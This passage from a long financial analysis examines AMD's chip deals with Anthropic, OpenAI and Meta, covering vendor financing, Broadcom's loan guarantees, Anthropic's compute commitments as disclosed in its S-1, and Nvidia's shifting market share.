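This makes the Anthropic deal better evidence of real demand than the other two, though still imperfect. Even at a fair price, Anthropic benefited from having a buyer lined up for billions of dollars of its shares months before it went public.

### Do these deals inflate demand?

The website Arkolith raised the accusation in *AMD's Anthropic Deal Turns MI450 Into a 2 GW Test*, asking whether AI demand is "being financed by the vendors that most need it to appear". This is vendor financing, in which a seller gives a customer money, shares or guarantees that help it buy. The newsletter Filings Digest (2026) called AMD's warrants "vendor financing structured as equity".

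Suppose a chipmaker invests $20 in an AI company, which then buys $100 of chips. The chipmaker reports $100 in sales, though $20 of that was its own money. Investors see rapid growth and bid up the chipmaker's shares. The chipmaker can then raise money more cheaply and invest in the next customer, whose order makes growth look even faster.

Warrants make the financing more circular because the chipmaker pays its customers in its own shares. AMD's stock rose nearly 9% on the day it announced the Meta deal, which made the shares it had promised to Meta and OpenAI more valuable and moved the stock closer to the price targets attached to them.

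The loop can also run backward if people don't spend enough on AI to cover the cost of the chips. AI companies will then order fewer chips, and the chipmaker will lose sales while its stakes in those companies lose value. It may also have to pay out on guarantees. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co called the financing "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies" in *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story carried by KSL.

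On any of the estimates above, AMD's investment would cover at most a quarter of Anthropic's purchase, and Anthropic would have to find the rest elsewhere. That helps defend the Anthropic deal, but the same defense fails for OpenAI and Meta, whose warrants could be worth most of what they pay AMD.

They can also say that AMD receives an asset, Anthropic's shares. This helps, but the shares would be poor protection against a slump in AI, because they would probably fall at the same time as AMD's chip sales.

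The better reply is that Anthropic has enough revenue and enough other investors to pay for chips without AMD's $5 billion.

Lenders have also taken risks on Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance Anthropic's data centers and Google-designed TPUs, much of it arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply. Investors lent $4.5 billion of this without a supplier's promise to cover their losses.

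But Broadcom did promise to cover losses on another $30 billion. Outside investors clearly believe Anthropic's demand is real, but most of their money went into debt that a richer company backed. Suppliers may not be creating the demand, but they are probably helping it grow faster and making it cheaper to finance.

### What a lease guarantee would do

The lease guarantee reportedly under discussion could matter more than the $5 billion, because AMD would take on losses that would otherwise fall on a data center's owner and its lenders.

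Suppose Anthropic signed a ten-year lease at 100 a year, AMD guaranteed all of it, and Anthropic stopped paying after four years. AMD would owe 600 over the remaining six. If the owner found a new tenant at 60 a year, and the contract let AMD deduct that rent, AMD would still owe 240. New tenants would be hardest to find in an AI slump, which is also when Anthropic would be most likely to stop paying.

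Google already provides this kind of support. According to Epoch AI, it backs the rent that Fluidstack, a cloud company, owes on five data centers for Anthropic. Developers borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York, Google can either pay missed rent and take over the lease or make a payment toward the debt of the developer, TeraWulf. In return for its backing, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

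Google gains from these guarantees because the buildings will hold its TPUs. AMD would have the same motive, since it can't deliver racks to Anthropic until there is somewhere to put them. But AMD has less money than Google to absorb a loss, and even its $5 billion pledge is large relative to its cash.

### Broadcom took on more risk than AMD

Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic's TPUs, has supported its purchases in two ways, both much larger than AMD's investment.

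The first is the $30 billion loan guarantee. A company set up for the purpose borrows money from investors led by Apollo-managed funds, buys more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the rent to repay the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the machines sold, and must then cover what the protected lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

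This lowers the cost of borrowing. The largest group of protected lenders accepted 5.75% interest, while the unprotected ones wanted 8.5%. On $24 billion of debt, the difference is $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the protected lenders also get their money back first.

Campbell and Pau, reporters at The Information, called the guarantee a "risky move" to boost demand for Broadcom's chips, and a bigger gamble than Nvidia's similar deals because Broadcom has less money.

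Broadcom will also support Anthropic by accepting $42 billion of notes, or IOUs, in place of some of its rent. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, so the notes could cover about a third of the total. If Anthropic paid in equal quarterly installments and used the notes evenly, Broadcom would receive about $6.3 billion each quarter, with $4.2 billion in cash and $2.1 billion in notes.

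Anthropic doesn't have to pay the 9% interest in cash either. The contract adds it to the debt every quarter, as Rijo found. A $100 note would grow to about $156 over five years. The rate rises to 13% for notes that Anthropic issues during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, so Broadcom could gain a lot if Anthropic does well. If Anthropic fails, Broadcom will have supplied years of computing in exchange for notes that may be worth little. Broadcom has some protection because it can bring in another company to provide the financing, and because Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April.

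The notes are less useful to Anthropic in a crisis than they appear. According to KSL, Anthropic warned investors that certain defaults could make much of its lease due at once and limit its ability to pay with the notes. It also warned that Broadcom's role as both supplier and lender creates "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to computing. Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before going public.

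AMD's announced deal leaves it less exposed than Broadcom, though a large lease guarantee would change that. AMD will invest up to $5 billion and, based on what has been disclosed, expects to be paid for its chips in cash.

The comparison also makes it harder to argue that AMD bought Anthropic's business. Broadcom offered Anthropic far more financial support, and Nvidia is also an investor in Anthropic. AMD's money may have been the usual price of competing for such a large customer, but it can't have made AMD's offer stand out much.

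### Do buyers prefer AMD's chips?

Meta's history with AMD is the best sign that a large customer likes the product. AMD (2026) told investors that Meta had installed "hundreds of megawatts" of its MI300 and MI350 accelerators before receiving its warrant. Meta also helped develop the Helios rack.

But Meta got 160 million shares. It may have needed persuading to go from hundreds of megawatts to 6 gigawatts, or it may have asked for what OpenAI got. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, called the agreement an important step "as we diversify our compute", which is a reason to want a second supplier rather than a claim that AMD's chips are better.

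OpenAI also had experience with AMD's hardware, having worked with the company since the MI300X, according to AMD. But OpenAI's agreement is still the weakest of the four as evidence that AMD won its customers, because the warrant is so large and AMD itself called it an inducement.

Microsoft's order looks the least like one AMD paid for, because AMD disclosed no shares or investment in return. Oracle's looks similar, based on the short description in AMD's quarterly results (AMD, 2025). But cloud companies buy what they expect to rent out. If Microsoft or Oracle bought the racks for OpenAI to use, the demand may have come from a customer that holds a warrant.

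Anthropic falls in between. It had used the MI355X before ordering Helios, and it gave AMD shares in return for the investment. It was also very short of computing capacity, so it had reason to order AMD's chips even if it would have preferred other chips.

The agreements are decent evidence that AMD's accelerators are good enough for the largest AI companies to use. They do little to show that those companies prefer AMD to Nvidia, because buyers will take both during a shortage and AMD offered incentives in three of the four deals.

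Repeat orders would normally settle the question, but OpenAI and Meta will earn more AMD shares as they buy more chips, so even an order for a second gigawatt from either would be hard to interpret. The same order from Anthropic would be more informative if AMD had already invested its full $5 billion by then. A large order from a company that received only chips from AMD would also be more informative.

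## How much does Anthropic still rely on Nvidia?

Anthropic relies on Nvidia more than it did when it signed with AMD in July 2026. Nvidia's chips then made up about a tenth of the capacity Anthropic had arranged. By November, Anthropic had contracts for Nvidia chips worth up to about $261 billion, which probably cover about a quarter of its planned capacity. Google's and Amazon's chips still account for more than half.

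Most of these figures come from the S-1 that Anthropic filed on 26 October and the amendments it filed on 2 and 10 November. Before then, outsiders had to rely on press releases and leaks.

### Anthropic's contracts by chip

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) calculates from the 2 November amendment that Anthropic has promised its three big cloud suppliers at least $276.2 billion. Anthropic gets the rest of its computing by renting from SpaceX and several neoclouds or by leasing chips directly.

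| Chip | Supplier | Date | Amount | Capacity | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU (mainly) | Google Cloud | March 2026, later amended | At least $121.3 billion | About 1 GW in 2026 | To July 2033 |
| Google TPU | Broadcom | 2026 | $125.2 billion before interest | About 3.5 GW from 2027 | Five years |
| Google TPU | Google and others | Not disclosed | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Not disclosed | Delivery 2028–2031 |
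| Amazon Trainium (mainly) | Amazon | April 2026 | At least $110.0 billion | Up to 5 GW | To April 2036 |
| Nvidia (mainly) | Microsoft | November 2025 | At least $44.9 billion | Up to 1 GW | To mid-2033 |
| Nvidia | SpaceX | May–October 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion | Not disclosed | Into 2029 |
| Nvidia | Nscale | August 2026 | $45 billion | 0.46 GW | Six years |
| Nvidia | Lambda | By September 2026 | Up to $41 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
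| Nvidia | Volta Infra | 2026 | $10 billion | 0.13 GW | Six years |
| AMD | AMD or a cloud company | July 2026 | $20–50 billion (estimate) | Up to 2 GW | From first half of 2027 |
| Undisclosed | Various | Various | Roughly $280 billion | Not disclosed | Up to 20 years |

The dollar amount and gigawatts in each row may not cover exactly the same contracts. For example, the TPU capacity comes from Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* (2026), which describes announcements made months before the S-1. "Mainly" marks cloud contracts where the supplier also rents out other companies' chips. The Lambda figure is the $86 billion maximum for Nscale and Lambda together, minus Nscale's $45 billion.

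The last row is Anthropic's $900.9 billion total minus every named contract except AMD's and the TPU estimate for 2028 to 2031. Much of it probably pays for buildings and power rather than chips.

Some of these amounts are much firmer than others. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon the difference if it spends less than the minimum. If it used only $100 billion of Google's computing by July 2033, it would still owe Google about $21.3 billion. Microsoft's contract also has a minimum, but Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

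The SpaceX contracts are easier to leave. Their fixed periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel with 90 days' notice (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Anthropic will spend the full $120.5 billion only if both companies continue the contracts into 2029. Excluding SpaceX, Anthropic's Nvidia contracts total about $141 billion.

### Why the press totals differ

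Press reports have put Anthropic's computing commitments at between $567 billion and about $800 billion, and Anthropic's own figure is now higher. The October S-1 left the overall total blank, so reporters and analysts worked out their own.

| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | Fortune, 26 October | $417 billion of signed agreements, plus the TPU estimate for 2028–2031 |
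| $600–750 billion | Draft S-1, reported 20 October | Cloud contracts and TPU leases, plus up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| About $800 billion | Commentary on the S-1, late October | Commitments across the filing |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | The same, updated |

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the lowest total. It dates the $417 billion of agreements to 31 December 2025, which can't be right, because Anthropic then had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases waiting to start, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Anthropic more likely signed the agreements later.

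The $750 billion figure comes from the Wall Street Journal's report on a draft of the S-1. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the draft included about $450 billion of cloud agreements and more than $160 billion of TPU leases through Broadcom. The remaining $150 billion was for deals that Anthropic hadn't signed yet.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, both put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to need more. One can reach a similar total, about $832 billion, by adding the S-1's $265.6 billion of purchase commitments at 30 June, $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started, and about $245 billion of obligations added later. However, Global Data Center Hub warns that these measures overlap.

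Anthropic supplied the missing figure on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported the new total of $895.4 billion and a $6.8 billion increase in the Google minimum within a week. The total rose to $900.9 billion on 10 November. Anthropic's table of obligations excludes the TPU estimate for 2028 to 2031, which would probably bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

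About half of Anthropic's compute commitments fall due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A contract for power in 2040 is little evidence of which chips Anthropic will be using then.

### The agreement with Microsoft and Nvidia

Anthropic's series of large Nvidia contracts began on 18 November 2025 with a three-way agreement that included Microsoft. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing on Microsoft's Azure cloud, running on Nvidia chips. In return, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

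The companies also announced that Anthropic would use up to 1 gigawatt of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. Engineers at Nvidia and Anthropic would tune Claude for Nvidia's chips and use what they learned to improve later designs. AMD's July deal also combines chips, an investment and joint engineering, though Nvidia's investment offer, made eight months earlier, was twice as large.

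Money can travel in a circle under this agreement too. Nvidia invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia. If Anthropic stopped paying, though, Microsoft would presumably still have the chips and could rent them to someone else. Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026 included "a portion" of the promised investment.

Anthropic later expanded its Azure commitment. The draft S-1 listed about $31 billion for Microsoft, but the filed version lists $44.9 billion, about 50% more than the original commitment. The increase may pay for more Nvidia chips, but it could also cover some of AMD's, because Microsoft is installing Helios racks in Azure for its AI customers.

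Payments under the contract were due to begin in November 2026, a year after the companies signed it. They could start slowly. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule.

### The Nscale agreement

In August 2026, five weeks after the AMD deal, news broke that Anthropic had agreed to rent 460 megawatts of Vera Rubin capacity from Nscale, a British neocloud. Anthropic would reportedly pay $45 billion over six years.

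That is $7.5 billion a year for 0.46 gigawatts, or about $16.3 billion per gigawatt per year. 22V Research (2026) reached nearly the same rate, about $16 billion per gigawatt per year, for both the Nscale and Lambda deals.

Nscale's price per gigawatt is far higher than AMD's, but it covers more than hardware. A gigawatt from Nscale would cost about $98 billion over the six years, while a gigawatt of AMD hardware might cost between $13.6 billion and $23 billion on the estimates for the July deal. Nscale's rent covers the use of a working data center, and it also has to cover Nscale's borrowing costs and profit. If Anthropic bought hardware from AMD, it would still need a building, cooling, electricity and staff, but it would own the racks after six years, whatever they were then worth.

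By a rough calculation, most of the rent would go toward recovering the cost of the data center and earning a return on it. Parekh puts the full cost of building a gigawatt of AI data center, including the chips, at $50 billion or more. Suppose Nscale spent $50 billion per gigawatt, wanted a 10% annual return, and expected the equipment to be worthless after six years. It would need about $11.5 billion a year to recover its money and earn that return, leaving just under $5 billion a year for electricity, staff and any construction costs above $50 billion.

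Even rents for the same chip vary a lot. Anthropic also has a $10 billion, six-year deal with Volta Infra for 133 megawatts of Vera Rubin capacity in Norway, according to Forkast. That works out to $12.5 billion per gigawatt per year, 23% less than Nscale's rate. Norway's hydropower can't explain most of the $3.8 billion gap, because a gigawatt running all year uses only about $0.6 billion of electricity at an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour. The two companies may be providing different services or measuring their megawatts differently.

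The Nscale deal is not entirely certain either. In discussing construction delays at Anthropic's suppliers, Parekh mentions that Anthropic can withdraw under a condition tied to a major project in West Virginia.

### How large is AMD's share?

AMD's hardware would be worth $20 billion to $50 billion if Anthropic took the full 2 gigawatts. That is about 2% to 5.5% of Anthropic's $900.9 billion total, or 3% to 7.5% of the contracts with a known chip, excluding the TPU estimate for later years.

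These percentages are too low, for the same reason that Nscale looks so expensive. The AMD figure covers only hardware, while most of the other contracts also cover buildings and power. Comparing capacity would be fairer, but Anthropic hasn't published gigawatt figures for SpaceX or Lambda.

The prices of the SpaceX and Lambda deals give a rough estimate of their capacity. Once SpaceX delivers everything, Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month, or $37.2 billion a year. At Nscale's rate, that would buy about 2.3 gigawatts. If Lambda's $41 billion also covers six years at that rate, it would buy about 0.4 gigawatts.

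| Chip | Planned capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium | 5.0 GW | 32% |
| Google TPU | 4.5 GW | 28% |
| Nvidia | 4.3 GW | 27% |
| AMD | 2.0 GW | 13% |

A reasonable range for AMD's share of planned capacity is about 7% to 14%. The share would fall to the low end if Anthropic stopped after the first gigawatt. It would rise to the high end if SpaceX charged twice Nscale's rate, because Anthropic would then get less Nvidia capacity for its money.

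Most of these capacities are maximums, and the table leaves out the TPUs due between 2028 and 2031. Those would lower everyone else's share.

### Was Anthropic ever mainly dependent on Nvidia?

Anthropic's long-term plans have never centered on Nvidia. Its financing agreements with Google and Amazon date from 2023 and 2024, well before the Azure deal. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) described its new TPU agreement with Google and Broadcom as "our most significant compute commitment to date".

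Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. About $5.0 billion of that was for computing under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under longer contracts. Rijo found that this short-term computing and a donation program were the main reasons Anthropic swung to an operating loss of $567 million.

SpaceX probably supplied much of Anthropic's Nvidia computing. InterCapital lists the original SpaceX contract at up to $45 billion through May 2029, an average of about $1.25 billion a month over three years. If Anthropic paid that rate all quarter, SpaceX's Nvidia chips alone made up 38% of Anthropic's computing bill.

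Nvidia-based computing's share of Anthropic's computing bill should rise further. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as it spent on all its computing in the third quarter. Nvidia-based computing could easily account for half of the bill in early 2027, even though it has a much smaller share of Anthropic's long-term plan.

22V Research, an investment research firm, expects this to be temporary. It forecasts that Nvidia's share of Anthropic's chips will peak in 2027, and that custom accelerators from Broadcom will make up more than 70% by the end of the decade. This forecast fits Anthropic's contracts. The SpaceX deals end in 2029 at the latest, and Anthropic has already arranged more TPUs for 2028 to 2031.

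### Did AMD replace Nvidia orders?

There is no sign so far that AMD took orders away from Nvidia. Anthropic signed with Nscale after the AMD deal and expanded its SpaceX contracts through October. Together with capacity from Lambda, these deals add roughly 1.5 to 2.2 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity on the same price assumptions, about as much as the maximum under the AMD deal. Some of the SpaceX and Lambda capacity may date from before 22 July.

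Anthropic paid extra for $5 billion of short-term computing, which it wouldn't have done if it had plenty of Nvidia chips on offer. It wrote in the draft S-1 that it had sought more capacity than its big cloud partners were willing to provide, and in the filed version it acknowledged having underestimated its needs in the past. Still, it is hard to rule out that Anthropic would have ordered even more from Nvidia if AMD hadn't been available.

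Anthropic's cautious planning may have contributed to the shortage. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company planned its computing around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay its bills if demand was weak. Revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later.

AMD's chips can't yet replace everything Nvidia's do. According to an estimate reported by Downing, less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to research and development. The work Anthropic has described for AMD's chips is inference, but research also includes training.

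Early 2027 will be a better test of whether AMD is displacing Nvidia at Anthropic, because Anthropic can then start canceling its SpaceX contracts, just as its first AMD Helios racks are due. If it gives SpaceX notice as the racks come online, AMD chips will have replaced Nvidia ones. Keeping both would suggest that Anthropic is still short of computing power.

Anthropic could make that switch more easily than most companies. It has spent years building software that assigns work to Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs across its clouds. Forlini describes this as a way to control costs and avoid depending on one supplier.

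### The greater dependence on Google and Amazon

Google's and Amazon's chips make up about 60% of the planned capacity in the estimate above, down from about 75% just after the AMD deal, mostly because Nvidia's share has grown. Google and Amazon would also be the hardest suppliers for Anthropic to leave, since their minimums run until 2033 and 2036.

Google and Amazon both own shares in Anthropic. Google bought about $10 billion of preferred shares under a March 2026 agreement and has offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets revenue targets and other conditions. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares under an April agreement and will provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches computing milestones. Amazon's further funding therefore depends on Anthropic's use of Amazon's data centers, much as AMD's investment reportedly depends on deployment.

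Google and Amazon's investments in Anthropic have been very profitable. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Both companies therefore have a strong reason to want Anthropic to succeed, even though they sell competing models.

Amazon and Google have limited formal control over Anthropic. The agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each company can waive its own cap. Their control over supply gives them more leverage than their shares do.

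Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are "multifaceted and complex", because they are its suppliers, investors, customers and competitors all at once. It says they could "prioritize their own compute needs" during a shortage. They might also learn enough about Anthropic's business from its computing needs to compete with it more effectively.

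SpaceX, Anthropic's largest source of Nvidia chips, also competes with it in developing AI models. SpaceX can cancel its contracts with Anthropic on the same 90 days' notice and could then take back the chips.

Anthropic's main response is a program called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and puts them in data centers run by other companies. The first of these data centers opened in 2026. The program lets Anthropic grow without waiting for Google, Amazon or Microsoft to offer more space. But its biggest equipment lease so far is for TPUs, so it still depends on Google's chip designs.

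The program could help AMD in the long run. Anthropic's stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments", so it can reserve a building now and have AMD, Nvidia and Broadcom compete later to supply the chips. Cooling and power equipment have to suit the chips, which limits how late Anthropic can decide. The program also carries risk because some of the companies running the buildings have short track records, as Anthropic acknowledged in the draft.

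The long contracts would become a problem if Anthropic's sales slowed. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while many of its own computing bills are fixed. Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon their minimums, so it would probably cut its SpaceX computing first and might never take AMD's second gigawatt, which would leave it more dependent on Google and Amazon.

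### A chip of its own

Anthropic could eventually reduce its dependence on all four chip designers by developing its own accelerator, and it buys enough computing to justify the design cost. So far, the only public evidence of such an effort is Quartz's report of preliminary talks with Samsung, and the four chip families in the S-1 all belong to other companies.

Even if the talks succeed, an Anthropic chip would probably take years to reach data centers. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs arriving between 2028 and 2031, so it doesn't seem to be relying on its own chip before then. If the chip did arrive, it might replace more TPUs than Nvidia GPUs, because Anthropic will probably be running most of its work on TPUs by that time.

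## Has Nvidia's position weakened?

Nvidia's data center revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, and in the latest quarter the increase was more than twice AMD's entire data center revenue. Nvidia has lost a little of its share of spending on AI chips, but mostly to chips that Google and other large companies design for themselves. AMD fell further behind Nvidia for most of the past two years and has only just begun to catch up.

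### What analysts expected

In July 2026, even analysts who liked AMD expected it to remain a distant second. Emarketer's Jacob Bourne predicted that AMD would gain market share slowly. Jon Peddie Research's *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*, written before Vera Rubin went on sale, counted more than 100 companies developing AI processors and said none seemed close to Nvidia in volume or revenue.

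That summer, Futurum expected AMD to sell $38 billion of GPUs in 2027. Analysts expected Nvidia to take in about $570 billion in its fiscal 2028, which covers nearly the same months, according to *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026). If data centers brought in 93% of Nvidia's revenue, as they do now, AMD's GPU sales would be about 7% of the combined total of those sales and Nvidia's data center sales. Futurum was one of the more optimistic firms following AMD, so other analysts probably expected lower AMD sales.

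The forecast for Nvidia soon looked too low. On 26 August, Nvidia told investors to expect revenue growth of 70% in fiscal 2028, while analysts had assumed 44%. Gerut calculated that this would mean $690 billion to $700 billion in revenue. AMD's $38 billion would then be less than 6% of the combined total. These comparisons are rough because Nvidia's data center revenue also includes networking equipment and ordinary processors.

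### Two years of results

Nvidia and AMD have both grown quickly in 2026. In May, Nvidia reported revenue of $81.6 billion for its latest quarter, and AMD (2026) reported $10.3 billion. By November, Nvidia's quarterly revenue was 42% higher and AMD's was 30% higher.

| | Nvidia, quarter to 25 October 2026 | AMD, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $115.8 billion | $13.4 billion |
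| Data center revenue | $107.6 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Data center growth over a year | 110% | 97% |
| Data center growth over the previous quarter | 21% | 27% |
| Gross margin | 74.8% | 54% |
| Revenue forecast for the next quarter | $130 billion | $17 billion |

The Nvidia results come from the company's release and Blackwood's *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (2026). The AMD results come from 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026).

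AMD fell further behind Nvidia in data center revenue over the year to the third quarter of 2025. HotHardware's *AMD Crushes Earnings With Record Revenue On AI Chip And Gaming Demand* gives AMD's data center revenue for that quarter as $4.3 billion, up 22% from a year earlier, which implies about $3.5 billion in the same quarter of 2024. Over the same year, Nvidia's data center revenue rose from about $30.8 billion to $51.2 billion.

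| Quarter | Nvidia data center | AMD data center | Nvidia's revenue as a multiple of AMD's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | $30.8 billion | $3.55 billion | 8.7 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $51.2 billion | $4.34 billion | 11.8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $89.0 billion | $6.73 billion | 13.2 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $107.6 billion | $8.55 billion | 12.6 |

Nvidia's quarters end about a month after AMD's, which makes its lead look slightly larger when sales are rising this fast. This affects every row, so it doesn't explain why the lead has grown. AMD's data center business more than doubled in two years, while Nvidia's more than tripled.

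The change between the last two rows is the first sign of AMD catching up, but it is small and may come more from server processors than from AI chips. TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026) notes that AMD's data center segment includes both EPYC server processors and Instinct accelerators. AMD doesn't publish separate revenue for each.

Lisa Su said that server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had both more than doubled in a year, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). If server processors grew by more than 100% and AMD's whole data center segment grew by 97%, then the rest of the segment, which is mainly accelerators, must have grown by less than 97%. Nvidia's data center revenue grew by 110%. AMD's accelerators therefore probably lost ground to Nvidia over the year,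 even though AMD had signed several of the industry's best-known customers.

That isn't as bad for AMD as it sounds, because the quarter came too early for most of its Helios orders.

### AMD's forecasts are stronger

AMD expects its total revenue to rise 27% in the fourth quarter, with data center growth speeding up as it makes more Helios racks and "Venice" processors. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion, 12% more than in its latest quarter, but the forecast quarter will have an extra week, according to secwatch.observer. At the same weekly rate, revenue for the usual 13 weeks would be about $121 billion, an increase of 4%.

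Nvidia tends to forecast cautiously. In August it predicted $108 billion for the October quarter and then beat that by 7%. If it beat its forecast by that much again, its underlying growth would be about 12%, still less than half of AMD's. Assuming all of AMD's extra revenue comes from data centers, Nvidia's data center business would go from 12.6 times the size of AMD's to roughly 9 or 10 times in a single quarter.

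Both companies have also given investors an idea of what to expect in 2027. AMD expects revenue to grow by more than 80%, with data centers contributing more than 80% of that year's total, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). AMD's 2026 revenue should be about $52 billion, which implies at least $94 billion in 2027, including $75 billion from data centers. Nvidia's revenue for the current fiscal year should be about $424 billion, and growth of 70% would take it to $720 billion.

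On those forecasts, Nvidia's data center business would be about nine times as large as AMD's in 2027. AMD would have regained nearly all the ground it had lost to Nvidia since 2024. Some of that gain would come from server processors, whose sales AMD thinks could double next year.

AMD gave OpenAI and Meta warrants for its shares. Under US accounting rules, shares given to customers as an incentive to buy generally reduce the revenue a company reports, so AMD's future sales figures could understate the value of what it ships to the two companies. Investors' concern about this made it one of the main subjects of AMD's November earnings call.

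### A growing market can hide lost share

Nvidia says it could sell far more than it can make. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told investors in August that "our demand is much greater than 70%", but that supply limited the growth he could promise. Gerut reported that Nvidia put the growth in demand at 100%.

If those numbers are right, demand in fiscal 2028 would be about $848 billion, and Nvidia would supply $720 billion of it. The remaining $128 billion is more than AMD's expected total sales in 2027. AMD could therefore meet all its targets and raise its market share by selling only to customers who wanted Nvidia chips but couldn't get them.

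The chip shortage is real, although Huang had an obvious interest in describing demand as enormous, and customers who are short of chips often order more than they need. If Nvidia's market share falls in 2027, the cause might be a lack of memory chips rather than a change in what buyers prefer.

A company's market share can also fall while its sales rise sharply. If Nvidia sold 80 of the 100 chips in a market one year and 150 of 200 the next, its share would drop from 80% to 75%, but its sales would nearly double. Nvidia's results so far show no sign of the drop in purchases that talk of a revolt suggests.

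China is an exception, because Nvidia has lost ground there. Its forecast for the January quarter assumes no revenue from data center computing in China. The loss is due much more to US export rules and Chinese suppliers such as Huawei than to AMD.

### Why "market share" has no single value

Nvidia's share of the AI chip market ranges from about 60% to more than 90%, depending on the measure. The figures vary this much because companies make chips for their own use as well as for sale, and because one chip may have several times the price or computing power of another.

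Suppose that in one quarter Nvidia sells 100 chips for 40 each and AMD sells eight for 30 each. Google pays its suppliers 15 each for 50 chips of its own design. Each Nvidia or AMD chip can do five units of computing, and each Google chip can do three.

| What one counts | Nvidia | Google | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent on GPUs only | 94% | Not counted | 6% |
| Money spent on all chips | 80% | 15% | 5% |
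| Computing power | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Number of chips | 63% | 32% | 5% |

These prices and quantities are invented, but the real market has the same features. Nvidia's share looks highest when measured in dollars, partly because its prices include a large profit, while Google doesn't pay itself a profit on the TPUs it keeps. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values Nvidia's and AMD's chips at what customers pay, but TPUs at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. If Google sold the same TPUs to Anthropic at a markup, Google's share in dollars would rise even if chip production stayed the same.

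Nvidia's share varies similarly in real data. It has about 93% of the data center revenue that it and AMD earn together, but 79% if Broadcom's AI chip revenue, which comes largely from in-house chips, is included. Nvidia accounted for just over 60% of computing power across all manufacturers, and Google and Amazon for most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's research from January.

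The computing figure changes slowly because it covers chips that buyers have accumulated over several years. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by Emberson for Epoch AI, estimated that this total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A company's share of this year's new chips could rise or fall sharply without changing the total much.

Epoch AI's estimates are also uncertain, because most companies don't disclose how many chips they sell. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's and AMD's reported revenue to estimate how many chips of each model they sold. The estimates cover chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese company Cambricon, but not Meta's MTIA or Microsoft's Maia. Including those would lower Nvidia's share, though probably not by much.

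Even "computing power" can be measured in more than one way. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares two measures of the world's AI chips. Their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times in a year, while their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. Arithmetic speed is easier to calculate from a specification sheet, but it misses improvements in memory and in the links between chips. A designer whose chips are especially good at running agents would have a bigger share on the second measure.

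### In-house chips have gained more than AMD

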